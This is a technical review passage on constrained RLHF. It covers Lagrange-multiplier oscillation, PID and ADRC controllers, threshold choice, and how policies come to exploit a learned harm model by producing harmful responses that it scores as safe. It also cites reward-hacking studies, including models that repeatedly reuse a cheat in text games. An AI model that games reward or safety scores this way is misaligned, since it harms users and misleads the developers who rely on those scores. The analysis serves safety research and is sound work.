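Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue for separate normalisation. They show that joint normalisation is equivalent to weighting the standardised reward by σ_r/σ_S and the standardised harm score by λσ_c/σ_S, where σ_r, σ_c and σ_S are the group's standard deviations of r, c and r − λc. If r and c are uncorrelated with σ_r = 1 and σ_c = 3, then λ = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.55 on the reward and 0.83 on the harm score, so the harm score outweighs the reward even though λ is below 1.

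Their experiments show that this can make a multiplier too strong or too weak. In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. With joint normalisation, even a fixed weight of 0.01 on lava cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. In a driving task, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance in real scenes was only 88.7%, against a target of 99%. With separate normalisation, compliance was 92.8%.

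Their reported multipliers are also on a different scale from those in Safe RLHF, because their weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. With one constraint, this is the same as dividing both weights by 1 + λ, so a multiplier of 0.9 in their system corresponds to λ = 9 in Safe RLHF.

Which method distorts the trade-off depends on the units. Joint normalisation divides r − λc by a single number, so one point of harm score still offsets λ points of reward. Under separate normalisation, it offsets λσ_r/σ_c points, an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but they prefer it because the multipliers behave more predictably in training.

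Separate normalisation can also magnify small differences in harm score. Suppose four responses to a prompt score +3, 0, 0 and −3. Their standard deviation is 2.12, so their standardised scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four responses scoring −3.9, −4, −4 and −4.1 get the same standardised scores. A difference of 0.1, which may be noise in the cost model, then has as much influence as a difference of 3. Joint normalisation has this effect only when r − λc varies little across the responses.

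This could make exploitation worse late in training, when most responses have similar harm scores. In the plain formulation, the effect of a further rise in λ fades as the scores converge, because it is proportional to their covariance with true harm. Under separate normalisation, suppose that each update changes log-probabilities in proportion to the advantages. The harm-score term then changes average true harm at a rate proportional to

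−λ · Corr(h, c) · σ_h,

where Corr is the correlation within the group and σ_h is the standard deviation of true harm. The spread of the harm scores has dropped out. If missed responses score even slightly lower than safe ones, the policy can continue moving towards them without slowing down.

That conclusion is an inference from the formula. Girgis and colleagues could not have observed the effect because their costs are simple indicators of whether a rule was broken, and their setup has no learned harm model with errors to exploit.

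*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalisation with a learned cost model, although its policies control robots. The cost model predicts the probability that a planned movement will touch an obstacle. The system averages the 16 highest predicted probabilities in each of 16 simulated attempts at a task, then compares the mean across the attempts with a threshold of 0.2. λ follows the standard update with a rate of 0.05. The researchers measured how well the cost model detects contact, but not whether the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

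They also set β to 0, so the ratio λ/β is undefined. Without a KL penalty, the pressure accumulates from one update to the next, and only clipping and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. *SafeDojo* used just 20 to 100 policy updates, and the starting value of λ had a large effect. On one task, the robot succeeded without touching an obstacle in 38% of attempts when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

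The multiplier changes slowly, which helps explain this sensitivity. The predicted cost cannot be negative, so λ can fall by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per update. A run that starts at 0.6 needs at least 40 updates to fall to 0.2, which may be longer than the whole of training. By contrast, Ji and colleagues found their results changed little with the starting value. Their λ reached its upper bound early in training, which would have removed most of the difference between starting points.

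## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and does that increase exploitation?

The standard update adds a multiple of the current violation to λ, so λ depends on the sum of all past violations. It keeps rising as long as the average harm score is above the threshold, even if the score is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks just as the score reaches the threshold, and the high λ then pushes the score below it. λ starts to fall, but the score also keeps falling until λ drops below its equilibrium value. The score then rises, but λ keeps falling until the score is back at the threshold, and by then λ is too low to stop the score from rising above it.

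In this invented example of the cycle, the threshold is 0 and the equilibrium value of λ is 1. After each update of λ, the average score falls by 2 points for each unit λ is above 1, or rises by 2 points for each unit it is below 1. The standard update adds half of the latest score to λ. The two right-hand columns include a correction called a proportional term, discussed below.

| Update | λ, standard | Score, standard | λ, with proportional term | Score, with proportional term |
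|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | +2 | 1.00 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.25 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | +0.63 |
| 5 | 0 | +2 | 1.09 | +0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | +2 | 1.27 | −0.09 |

λ has the right value at the start, but the score doesn't, so the update moves λ away. After six updates both are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever.

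Control engineers call this kind of rule an integral controller, because it acts on the accumulated error. When an error rises and falls in a regular wave, its running total follows a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) behind. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treated the Lagrange multiplier as an integral controller. They found this lag between cost and multiplier in a simulated four-legged robot, where both oscillated throughout training.

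### Where the friction comes from

Stooke and colleagues start from an analysis that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. Let x be the parameters that training adjusts, f(x) the quantity to minimise and g(x) the violation. The parameters follow ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and the multiplier follows λ̇ = αg, where a dot means the rate of change during training. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

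ẍ + Aẋ + α · g(x) · ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term acts like the spring, pulling x back towards the point where the violation is zero. The middle term acts like friction, and its strength depends on how sharply f and g curve. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way there.

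In the language-model problem, the KL penalty supplies the curvature that damps the multiplier's oscillation. The average reward and average harm score are linear in the response probabilities, so they have no curvature.

A simplified model of training shows how much friction this provides. Suppose that each response's log-probability changes at a rate κ times its advantage in r − λc, net of the KL charge. The policy then keeps the exponential form of π_λ, but its cost pressure m lags behind the multiplier:

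ṁ = κ · (λ − βm).

The pressure moves towards λ/β, its value in the optimal policy, but takes time to get there. Near the equilibrium pressure m*, combining this with the multiplier's update gives

m̈ + κβ · ṁ + ακV · (m − m*) = 0,

where V is the variance of the harm score. The oscillation disappears only if α is at most κβ²/(4V). Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 therefore means that λ has to move 100 times more slowly, if κ and V stay the same. A weak KL penalty both increases the pressure that a given λ exerts and removes the friction that would stop it from overshooting. The model leaves out clipping and sampling noise, so the exact limit won't carry over to real training.

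Proofs that the standard method converges also usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training can therefore produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### Reacting to the current violation

Stooke and colleagues replace the standard update with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a common design in industrial control:

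λ = max(0, K_P · violation + K_I · sum of violations + K_D · latest rise in cost).

The three constants set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the standard update.

The proportional term reacts to the current violation at once and disappears when the violation does. In the example above, K_P = 0.25 shrinks the swings by about 30% per update. It also raises the first peak of λ from 2 to 2.5, because it adds most when the violation is largest. In Platt and Barr's equation, it adds K_P · ∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can only increase the friction. *SPPID* (2026) interprets the same term as an addition to the Lagrangian, like the squared-violation penalty in the augmented Lagrangian method.

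The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues ignore falls in cost, so the term resists increases without slowing decreases. It can prevent overshoot, though their analysis suggests it may also cause instability. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero at the limit. Without the integral term, the cost would settle above the limit, at whatever violation kept λ high enough to hold it there.

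They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Under the standard update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. In one task with a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, which ranged from 50 to 200.

A larger K_I also reduced the oscillations, but the robots then earned less reward because λ swung between extremes. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The proportional term therefore made the choice of K_I less critical.

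### Later tests on robots

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from PID control. Their 2,480 training runs covered eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Most held λ fixed at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to map how reward and cost depend on it. The best λ differed widely between tasks and cost limits, and results at the same λ varied considerably between random seeds.

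The other runs compared the best fixed λ with the standard update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. No method was consistently best. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the standard update had an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62, while PID had a return of 22.34 but a cost of 27.47. On another task with a limit of 25, PID had the highest return and met the limit.

Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Their K_P was at least 2,500 times smaller than the values in Stooke and colleagues' main experiments. By their formula, a violation of 20 would add only 0.002 to λ through the proportional term. The results show that a PID controller can perform poorly with unsuitable settings, but they provide little evidence about how well strong damping works.

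Tuning may also be harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers with more than one constraint and found they tracked the limits stably only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001.

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is meant to need less tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, made two changes. First, the controller follows a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, so a large initial violation doesn't raise λ sharply. Second, it continuously estimates how far the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ, such as noise or changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to compensate. They prove that PID control is a special case of ADRC and that, with a suitable gain, ADRC has a shorter lag than integral control.

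Their headline result is a reduction in violations of up to 74%. That figure matches a comparison on one task, RacecarGoal, where the cost exceeded the limit in 79.25% of training under PID and 20.43% under ADRC with the best of three gains. With the worst gain, the rate was 69.98%. In the main comparison, which covered four learning algorithms on two tasks, ADRC reduced the violation rate relative to PID by between 3% and 42%:

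| Algorithm and task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68.5% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TD3, CarPush | 80.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

The gradual target accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33.1% to 65.4%, though PID was still worse at 79.3%.

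A single multiplier also applies the same penalty in safe and dangerous situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce a different multiplier for each state of the robot and its surroundings. Using a network makes oscillation worse, because raising the multiplier near a hazard can also raise it in nearby safe states. Later training can erase penalties that are still needed.

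Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the squared violation, which acts immediately, like the proportional term in PID. ALaM also calculates a target value for each multiplier and trains the network to match it, rather than pushing the network's parameters directly up or down. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds each, ALaM had the best overall combination of high return and low cost. Training oscillated more when the researchers pushed the parameters directly instead. Their convergence proof assumes a convex problem and a network that can represent the multipliers exactly, and neither is guaranteed in practice.

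In all these robot tasks, the simulator supplies the cost. When a robot touches a hazard, the simulator records the contact, and there is no learned cost model that could miss it. The experiments therefore show how to reduce constraint violations, but they cannot show whether damping reduces exploitation.

### Oscillation in language models

There is much less published evidence on how λ moves in language-model training. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, plot one multiplier over 20 training steps. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They started from a model they had already trained at λ = 2, then let λ change with a cap of 10. λ rose while the average harm score was above the threshold and fell once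 the score was below it.

This is the first half of the cycle in the example, but 20 steps are too few to show whether the oscillation would continue or die out. The settings list an averaging window of 128 harm scores, which would cover eight steps at 16 responses per step. λ may therefore have been responding partly to earlier versions of the policy, which would have lengthened the lag.

Du and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their method can exceed the threshold. The bound applies to a policy picked at random from all the iterations, so it describes the average over training. Developers normally release the last model, which may be at any point in the cycle. A run whose average score alternates between +2 and −2 meets a threshold of 0 on average, even if the final model scores +2.

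*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the gap with a simple game in which one player raises the product of two numbers and the other lowers it. If both players follow the slope with step size α, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outward. The average of their positions can still be close to the solution.

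Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next violation. In their language-model experiment, it replaces the current violation v_t with

2v_t − v_{t−1} = v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1}).

The first part is the standard integral update. The changes in the second part add up to the current violation over time, so the optimistic update is a form of proportional–integral control. (They apply it to the logarithm of λ.)

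Li and colleagues prove that their full method, which also makes an optimistic update to the policy, brings the last policy and multiplier to the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof requires bounded scores, suitable step sizes, some policy that stays strictly within the constraint, and a reference policy that gives every response a probability above some fixed minimum. For a neural network with sampling errors, they prove only that the last policy ends up in a region around the optimum, which is larger when the errors are larger.

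The paper illustrates the difference with two responses and β = 0.05. The first response earns 1 point of reward and the second none, but the constraint limits the first to 30% of outputs. With both step sizes at 0.6, the standard method oscillated without settling, while the optimistic one converged.

The failure depends on the step size and the order of the updates. Near the solution, if the policy and λ update at the same time, a small deviation grows by about 2% per update at a step size of 0.6, but shrinks at any step size below about 0.24. If λ instead updates after the policy, using the new policy, the deviation shrinks by about 1.5% per update even at 0.6. Smaller steps or updating λ after the policy can also stop the oscillation here.

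Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method met the constraint and scored better on both reward and harm, but those scores came from the same reward and cost models used in training. The experiment therefore shows more stable optimisation of those scores, but does not show how true harm changed.

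### What oscillation does to true harm

The four-response example shows how oscillation can increase exploitation. Suppose λ alternates between 0.1 and 1, spending half the time at each value and staying there long enough for the policy to become optimal for that value.

| λ | Average harm score | Plain harmful | Missed harmful | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.32 | 68.8% | 3.1% | 0.72 |
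| 1 | −2.79 | 1.0% | 58.8% | 0.60 |
| Alternating between 0.1 and 1 | −0.24 | 34.9% | 31.0% | 0.66 |
| Steady at 0.55 | −1.08 | 14.8% | 24.7% | 0.40 |
| Steady at 0.43 | −0.26 | 26.1% | 16.6% | 0.43 |

Average true harm is 0.66 when λ alternates, compared with 0.40 when it stays at the midpoint of 0.55. The low phase allows plainly harmful responses, while the high phase favours harmful responses that the cost model misses. The policy spends no time at intermediate values of λ, where safe, helpful responses are most common.

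The last row allows a fairer comparison. Over a complete cycle of the standard update, λ returns to its starting value, so if it never reaches zero or an upper limit, the violations add up to zero and the average score equals the threshold. The right comparison for a run with an average score of −0.24 is therefore a steady run at nearly the same score, which needs a λ of about 0.43. Compared with that run, alternation raises true harm from 0.43 to 0.66 and nearly doubles the share of missed responses, from 16.6% to 31.0%.

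The damage depends on how fast λ alternates. If it switches much faster than the policy can respond, the cost pressure stays close to its average of 0.55, and true harm stays close to 0.40. Slow swings increase true harm more because the policy has time to follow them. The effect is also small if λ is high throughout. For example, alternating between 1 and 2 gives a true harm of 0.78, and a steady λ with the same average score gives 0.76.

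The final model depends on when in the oscillation training stops. At λ = 0.1, the model gives plainly harmful responses, which show up in its harm score. If training stops at λ = 1 instead, the harm score is very low because it leaves out the harmful responses that the cost model misses. A developer who saves several versions during training and releases the one with the lowest harm score would choose the version with the most exploitation.

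Damping can keep the policy close to the threshold, but it does not correct the harm score. Stooke and colleagues note that the PID terms do not change the equilibrium. With a threshold of −2.79 in this example, a perfectly damped controller would settle at λ = 1, where most responses are missed ones. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the two problems separately. It adds a correction to the estimated cost, then passes the corrected estimate to a PID controller.

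### Does exploitation outlast a peak in λ?

If the policy were always optimal for the current λ, exploitation would fall as soon as λ did. Chittepu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use a formula for the optimal policy π_λ that depends on the current multiplier but not on earlier ones. At λ = 0.5, a policy trained through a peak of λ = 2 would therefore be the same as one trained with λ never above 0.5.

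With finite steps, the effect of the peak fades gradually. In the simplified model above, the extra cost pressure decays at the rate κβ. If κβ is 0.05 per update, the pressure halves in about 14 updates. With β ten times smaller, halving takes about 140 updates, which could be longer than the rest of the run. λ may also fall slowly, especially under Safe RLHF's logarithmic update.

Missed responses could also persist because they do well on both scores. In the four-response example, a missed response has r − λc = 3 + 4λ, and no other response has a higher value at any λ. Lowering λ reduces its advantage over safe responses but never reverses it, so only the KL penalty can make missed responses less common.

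Suppose λ drops from 1 to 0.5 after the policy has become optimal at 1. A missed response still leads a safe helpful one by 2.5 points on r − λc, but with β = 1 the KL penalty subtracts 4 more points from it, so it becomes less common relative to the safe response. If the same policy continued training with β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract only 0.4 more points, and missed responses would keep becoming more common even though λ had fallen. Under such a weak penalty, missed responses would eventually dominate even without a peak in λ. But if they were very rare at the start, a peak could make them common enough for training to sample and reinforce them sooner.

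Reduced exploration could also slow the recovery. The policy learns from the responses it produces, and at λ = 2 only 4.4% of them are safe in this example. About half of all groups of 16 responses to the prompt would then contain no safe response, so the policy would get little direct evidence that a safe, helpful answer also earns a good reward.

The evidence that bad behaviour persists comes from other settings. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Without extra penalties, most responses came to contain undesirable patterns that the reward model favoured. These patterns also appeared in the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. This supports the idea that high-scoring faults keep spreading while the reward favours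 them, but the experiment had no multiplier that rose and fell.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports persistence over a shorter span. Three models played a series of text games with a built-in way to cheat, each with a record of its earlier games in its context. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once a model had used it, that model almost always used it again. This persistence came from the record in context, whereas persistence after a peak in λ would come from changes to the model's weights. Neither study shows how quickly a policy abandons missed responses once λ falls, and the language-model experiments of Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not track true harm during that part of training.

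## How does the choice of threshold change the amount of exploitation?

If training converges, λ stops changing when the average harm score equals the threshold. By choosing a threshold, a developer therefore also chooses how strongly training pushes the policy to lower its harm score, usually without knowing how strong that push will be. Chittepu and colleagues call the resulting λ a shadow price, the economist's term for what one more unit of a limited resource is worth.

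The price follows from the Lagrangian. Let V(d) be the highest value of E[r] − β · KL that a policy can reach while meeting threshold d. V(d) is the lowest point of the function g(λ), and d enters g only through the term λd. A small change in d also moves the best λ slightly, but g is flat at its lowest point, so that movement has no first-order effect. This leaves

dV/dd = λ.

Tightening the threshold by one small unit costs λ units of reward, net of the KL charge.

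### The four-response example at different thresholds

The next table shows the λ that brings the average harm score to each threshold for the dangerous prompt from the earlier example, with β = 1.

| Threshold | λ | Plain harmful | Missed harmful | Average reward | KL | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30.0% | 14.5% | 2.31 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.54 | 15.9% | 23.7% | 2.23 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
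| −3 | 1.09 | 0.5% | 65.1% | 2.51 | 2.59 | 0.66 |
| −3.9 | 2.05 | 0.0% | 96.1% | 2.93 | 4.29 | 0.96 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −1 removes more plainly harmful responses than it adds harmful responses that the cost model misses. True harm is lowest at a threshold of about −1.1 and higher at any stricter threshold. At −3, it is well above its level at 0.

Lowering the threshold reduces reward minus KL. It falls by 0.46 between thresholds of 0 and −1, which lies between the two values of λ, and by 1.53 between −1 and −3, or 0.76 per point. Average reward rises as the threshold goes from −1 to −3, because missed responses earn 3 points. The decline over that range comes entirely from the KL penalty, which grows because the policy often gives a response that the reference policy gave only 1% of the time. A developer who plotted only reward and harm score would see both improve.

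A high, steady λ can come from a biased score or a hard set of prompts as well as from a strict threshold. If the cost model adds 1 to every harm score, a threshold of 0 on the biased score is equivalent to a threshold of −1 on the original one, and λ settles at 0.54 instead of 0.40. The mix of prompts matters because the threshold applies to their average score. If half the prompts are harmless and always score −3, a threshold of −1 lets the dangerous prompt average +1. λ then drops from 0.54 to 0.27, and true harm on that prompt rises from 0.40 to 0.54. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of safety-related and unrelated prompts at the start of every round, so the same threshold would have differed in strictness from round to round.

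The effect of a threshold also depends on the starting model. Chittepu and colleagues set the threshold at −4 for a Llama model whose average harm score was already low, and at +0.8 for a Qwen model that needed a looser limit. Qwen still had the higher multiplier λ, about 2.0 against 0.6 for Llama. It is hard to judge exploitation from λ or the threshold without also measuring true harm.

### Thresholds that no policy can meet

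In the example, no response scores below −4. Meeting thresholds of −3.9, −3.99 and −3.999 takes a λ of about 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, so λ must rise by roughly one unit each time the threshold's distance from −4 shrinks tenfold. Only a policy that always gave the missed response would average exactly −4, and no finite λ produces that policy. If the threshold is below −4, the violation never disappears, so λ rises at every update for as long as training runs, and the policy ends up giving the missed response almost every time.

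Chittepu and colleagues note that the optimal λ need not be finite, and they restrict their search to a fixed interval. Their proof also assumes that some policy stays strictly below the threshold, which rules out the impossible cases in advance. In practice a developer discovers them by trying. For the Llama model, choosing the best of 20 sampled responses, they found:

| Threshold | λ | Average harm score |
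|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot be met |

Tightening the threshold by the last feasible quarter-point raised λ tenfold. The method only chooses among 20 samples, so how far it can lower the harm score depends on the lowest scores in each batch. A trained policy can make rare low-scoring responses common, so it might get below −5, but we couldn't tell from the harm score whether those responses were safe.

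The averages in the table fall slightly below the thresholds because the researchers deliberately overestimate λ. They resample the calibration prompts 10,000 times and take the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers. The higher λ helps keep the harm score below the threshold, but it increases true harm if true harm has already started to rise with λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF does, limits the cost pressure and so makes more thresholds impossible to meet. With β = 1 in the four-response example, the average then cannot fall below about −3.34, however high λ goes. Safe RLHF uses β = 0.1, which allows ten times the pressure, so this limit would rarely matter there.

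The division does help keep training stable when a constraint is impossible to meet. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated agent with a constraint never to touch the ground, which it could not satisfy. Without normalised multipliers, the policy updates grew larger and larger until the agent's performance collapsed. Capping λ would also limit the damage, but it can hide the fact that no policy meets the constraint.

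### Thresholds that developers have used

Dai and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. Under their first threshold, 0, the average response only had to be no worse than borderline. The later threshold of −3 was much stricter, since a response that scores −3 has a predicted probability of about 5% of being worse than borderline.

The threshold of −3 was probably stricter than the number suggests. The cost model's training loss for the second and third rounds included a small penalty on squared scores, which pulls every score towards zero. With only the classification terms and this penalty, the loss for a response that is certain to be safe is lowest at a score of about −3.4. The ranking term can push the safer response in a pair further down, so −3 was not necessarily close to the lowest score possible, but a policy would have had to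 score as clearly safe on most prompts to reach it. The paper does not compare different thresholds within a round.

Du and colleagues do make such a comparison for their primal-dual version of DPO. They trained with four thresholds and scored the results on a test set from the Safe RLHF project:

| Threshold | Average harm score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | +3.05 | −9.96 |
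| 1.5 | +4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | +5.63 | +1.66 |

They chose 1.495 as a good compromise. As the theory predicts, a looser threshold gave more reward and a higher harm score, but the size of the changes is harder to believe. Moving from 1.495 to 1.5 changes the violation by 0.005, yet the harm score rose by 1.5 points and the reward by 5.7. Over 20 training steps, chance differences between runs seem a more likely explanation than the threshold. The same appendix reports an average harm score of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14 for a model trained at a fixed λ of 3. Both are better than the chosen setting's results, although the paper presents the adaptive version as stronger.

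No person judged the responses in this comparison. The team used Safe RLHF's unified cost model to update λ and its first-round cost model to score the results. Both models come from the same project and share some training data, so they may well make the same errors. If true harm began to rise somewhere between 1.6 and 1.4, this table could not show it.

### What an average constraint lets through

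Under an average constraint, low scores on some responses can offset high scores on others. Missed responses offset more than most because they are scored as exceptionally safe. Suppose two dangerous prompts, A and B, are equally common and the threshold is −1. If the policy always answers B with a missed response scoring −4, its average score on A can be as high as +2. It can therefore answer A with plain harmful responses scoring +4 60% of the time and safe, helpful ones scoring −1 the other 40%. Four in five of its responses are then harmful, but the overall average is exactly −1, which satisfies the constraint.

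An optimal policy would not go that far, but it would go part of the way. Suppose both prompts have the plain harmful, safe helpful and refusing responses from the earlier example, and only B also has the missed response.

| | λ | Average score, A | True harm, A | Average score, B | True harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed responses on either prompt | 0.92 | −1.00 | 3.6% | −1.00 | 3.6% |
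| Missed responses possible on B | 0.64 | −0.45 | 13.6% | −1.55 | 40.5% |

The cost model makes no mistakes on prompt A, but plain harmful responses to A still become almost four times as common. This happens because the harmful responses the model misses on B lower the average predicted cost, which lowers λ. Missing harm in one area can therefore weaken the constraint in every other area, and a developer who watched for a high λ as a warning sign would not notice.

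Giving each prompt category its own constraint and multiplier would limit offsetting to prompts within the same category. It would also raise λ on A, where the score is reliable, and leave B with the same problem.

### Constraints on more than the average

A limit on every single response would prevent offsetting altogether, but Du and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, drop it as impractical. The four-response example shows what they gave up. If the policy may never use a response that scores above 0, and otherwise only maximises reward minus the KL charge, plain harmful responses disappear and true harm is 0.08. No threshold on the average gets it below 0.395. The gain comes from the fact that a response has nothing to gain from scoring further below the limit. (Rectified penalties try to get the same effect in ordinary training.)

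The limit still has to be set correctly. At −1.5 per response, only refusals and harmful responses that the cost model misses remain, and true harm is 0.50. At −3, the only permitted response is a harmful one that the model misses.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but demand statistical confidence that the policy meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy under the constraint

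average score + K · standard deviation ≤ threshold,

where K depends on the batch size, the size of a held-out test set and the chosen confidence level. After training, the method scores the model's responses to the held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The developer then knows that the attempt failed, which is more than a plain multiplier stuck at a high value would tell them.

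The standard deviation changes more than the margin for error. In the training gradient, a response with score c counts as if its score were

c + K · (c − μ)² / (2s),

up to a constant, where μ is the policy's average score and s the standard deviation. The second term penalises responses far from the average in either direction. Once a response is more than s/K below the average, an even lower score makes its penalty larger. While missed responses are an unusual minority with extreme scores, this works against them, an effect the paper does not discuss.

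The protection depends on the threshold. The next table shows the four-response example under the constraint with K = 0.5, which is roughly the value their formula gives for batches of 128, a 90% confidence level and 4,000 test prompts.

| Threshold | True harm, limit on the average | True harm, average plus 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| −3 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The deviation term halves true harm when the threshold is −1. At a threshold of −3, most responses are already harmful ones that the cost model misses, so the safe responses are the outliers and the term eliminates them.

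The guarantee covers only the harm score. With a probability of at least, say, 90%, the returned model's average harm score is below the threshold, provided that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. A model that gives only harmful responses that the cost model fails to detect passes easily. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also treat scores above 0 as harmful, although they train their cost model on rankings alone, which leave the zero of the scale arbitrary.

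The HC-RLHF experiments test whether the method meets its guarantee about the score. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the held-out test and none violated the constraint on further data. The paper also reports results for one 3-billion-parameter model per method at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF succeeded by its own measure, but a policy that reaches −12 has also been under more pressure to find whatever the cost model scores lowest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. On a separate set of prompts from eight safety categories, HC-RLHF won 27.71% of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 16.87%, and the rest were ties. The paper does not repeat these comparisons across thresholds.

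A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Chittepu and colleagues explain that it does so because a limit on the average can allow rare but severe failures, and they describe the constraint as one of distributional dominance. In the simplest version of dominance, the policy's share of responses above any given score may not exceed the share in a benchmark distribution. If 4% of the benchmark's responses score above 0, the policy cannot have 14% there, however low its other responses score. This would stop the missed responses to prompt B from offsetting plainly harmful ones to prompt A.

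A dominance constraint doesn't keep the policy away from harmful responses that the cost model misses. These responses have the lowest scores, so moving probability towards them always makes the constraint easier to satisfy. Limits on single responses, on confidence bounds and on whole distributions all use the same harm score, so each one allows a harmful response that the cost model scores at −4.

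### A threshold that stops the optimisation

A threshold can also protect against the errors of a learned score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study rewards that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of text quality. A higher score from a reward model goes with better text only up to some level, after which quality falls as the score keeps rising. They constrain training to keep each score from passing that level, with Lagrange multipliers serving as weights that reduce a reward model's influence as its score approaches the level.

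The same idea applied to the harm score would give it a lower limit. In the four-response example, true harm is lowest when the average score is about −1.1. A developer who knew this could set the threshold at −1.1 and treat a lower average as an error to correct. Under Safe RLHF's usual rule, a policy that overshoots to −3 still satisfies the constraint. λ then falls, which eventually brings the average back up, but no term in the objective penalizes the low score itself.

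Finding the level requires a measure of quality that the developer trusts more than the reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlation between the component reward models significantly affects where the levels lie, so testing each model separately can give the wrong answer. Their adaptive method finds the levels within a single training run, instead of many separate ones, by using a gradient-free search, which tries settings and compares the results. It still needs trusted evaluations throughout the run, because the developer can't otherwise tell when quality has begun to fall.

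Ideally, human labels would be the trusted measure of harm. The number needed depends on how precisely the developer wants to compare thresholds. In the example, true harm is 0.40 at a threshold of −1 and 0.66 at −3. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard (5% significance and 80% power) takes about 55 labelled responses at each threshold. True harm at a threshold of 0 is 0.45, so distinguishing it from −1 takes nearly 1,600 at each. A developer can thus detect serious over-tightening with a few dozen labels per threshold, but needs far more to locate the best threshold.

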